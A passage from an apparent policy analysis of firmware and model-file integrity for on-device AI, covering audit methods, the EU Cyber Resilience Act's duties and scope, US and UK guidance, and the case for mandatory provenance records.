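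Intel's documents leave open whether the NPU enforces a minimum firmware version. An auditor could test this by installing an older signed firmware release, with a matching driver, on a spare laptop. If the NPU starts, it has no minimum version above that release. If it doesn't start, the cause could be a minimum version or a compatibility problem, and the auditor needs Intel's help to determine which.

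An auditor would find less on a Windows laptop running Phi Silica. The auditor could check Microsoft's signature on the update, but Microsoft's notes give little detail about what changed. In either case the results apply only to the day of the audit, because an automatic update could replace several of the files that night.

### What the EU requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers have had to report attacks and serious incidents since 11 September 2026. Their other main duties begin on 11 December 2027:

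- Integrity: where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, a product must protect data, programs and configuration "against any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user".
- Updates: manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and distribute updates securely. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. Where technically feasible, they must come separately from new features.
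- Availability: each security update must remain available for at least 10 years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.
- Components: manufacturers must write an SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". Regulators can request it, but manufacturers don't have to show it to users.

These requirements don't mention signatures, version floors or attestation, so a manufacturer can choose its own methods if they suit the risks. Detailed standards should eventually make that choice easier to audit. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard, which covers general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are being developed.

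The reporting duty already applies to products regardless of when they went on sale, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. If Intel learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the driver of an NPU sold in the EU, it would therefore have to report the flaw. Under the deadlines in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

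An auditor may struggle to check the 24-hour reporting deadline. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The auditor would have to rely on the manufacturer's own records.

### Whether firmware and model files are covered

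The Cyber Resilience Act almost certainly covers NPU firmware. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) treats software that a device needs to work as part of the device, even if the user downloads it separately. Its example is a printer driver, and an NPU needs its firmware at least as much as a printer needs its driver.

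Weights are a harder case because the Act defines software as something that "consists of computer code", which the draft guidance explains as machine code or source code. A file that contains only weights doesn't fit this definition well, since weights are numbers that code multiplies. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* reads the definition broadly, but still as code that lets someone give orders to a computer. A Python loader fits that description. A chat template probably does too, and so does a compiled workload, which contains instructions for the accelerator.

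Weights inside a commercial product are more clearly protected, because the integrity duty covers the product's data as well as its programs. The duty should therefore apply to Phi Silica in Windows and Gemini Nano in Chrome from December 2027. The Commission has left how the Act relates to the EU's AI Act for possible later guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

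A model that customers use only on a provider's servers is usually outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software must reach the user's side, for example by download, to count as a product. Remote processing can still be covered when a product needs it to perform one of its functions. Sharif's statement that models deployed as services are products under the Act is therefore too broad.

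### US and UK guidance

US and UK guidance on AI supply chains is mostly voluntary. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommend using digital signatures and checksums to check where AI files came from and whether anyone has changed them. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends checking the integrity and provenance of an acquired model before using it.

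The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also tells developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. This takes little effort and would help with the laptop audit, as long as the developer publishes the hashes somewhere besides the hub that hosts the files.

Federal purchasing rules could have made such records more common in the US, but in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that agencies collect a standard security attestation from software suppliers. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs.

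### Whether to make records mandatory

The main argument for a legal requirement is that publishers can record a build with little effort while it runs, but outsiders may never be able to reconstruct it later. Liu and Tsai, for example, couldn't reproduce a quantized Qwen model. Companies that want good records also can't easily get them from suppliers who have no reason to keep them.

Critics worry about the burden on small companies and volunteers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, small companies will be able to use a simpler documentation form, and regulators can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. Nor can they fine open-source stewards, the organizations that provide sustained support for open-source software. Someone who shares free software without commercial activity is generally outside the Act. These exemptions are reasonable, but they probably mean the Act doesn't cover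 many of the volunteers who quantize popular models. A company that builds such a model into its product has to check it for security risks, but no one has to do that for a person who downloads it at home. Conversion tools could fill much of this gap by writing the record automatically.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection when the record covers training data or firmware source code. A developer can publish a hash of its training set without revealing the documents, and regulators can examine confidential files privately. The public then has to trust the regulator's conclusions, which is better than relying on the developer's word alone. A publisher that quantizes public weights with public software has much less to protect.

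The most serious objection to a mandate is that it could produce paperwork nobody verifies. A developer could sign a statement that its training data contains no poisoned documents, satisfy the rule, and leave an auditor no better informed. A false signed statement might serve as evidence in court later, but it wouldn't protect anyone before then. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by first requiring disclosure of facts outsiders can test, such as the hash of every released file, the inputs to each quantization and the reference hashes for firmware. They could also pay independent laboratories to rebuild a random sample of quantized models each year, so that publishers would know someone might check.
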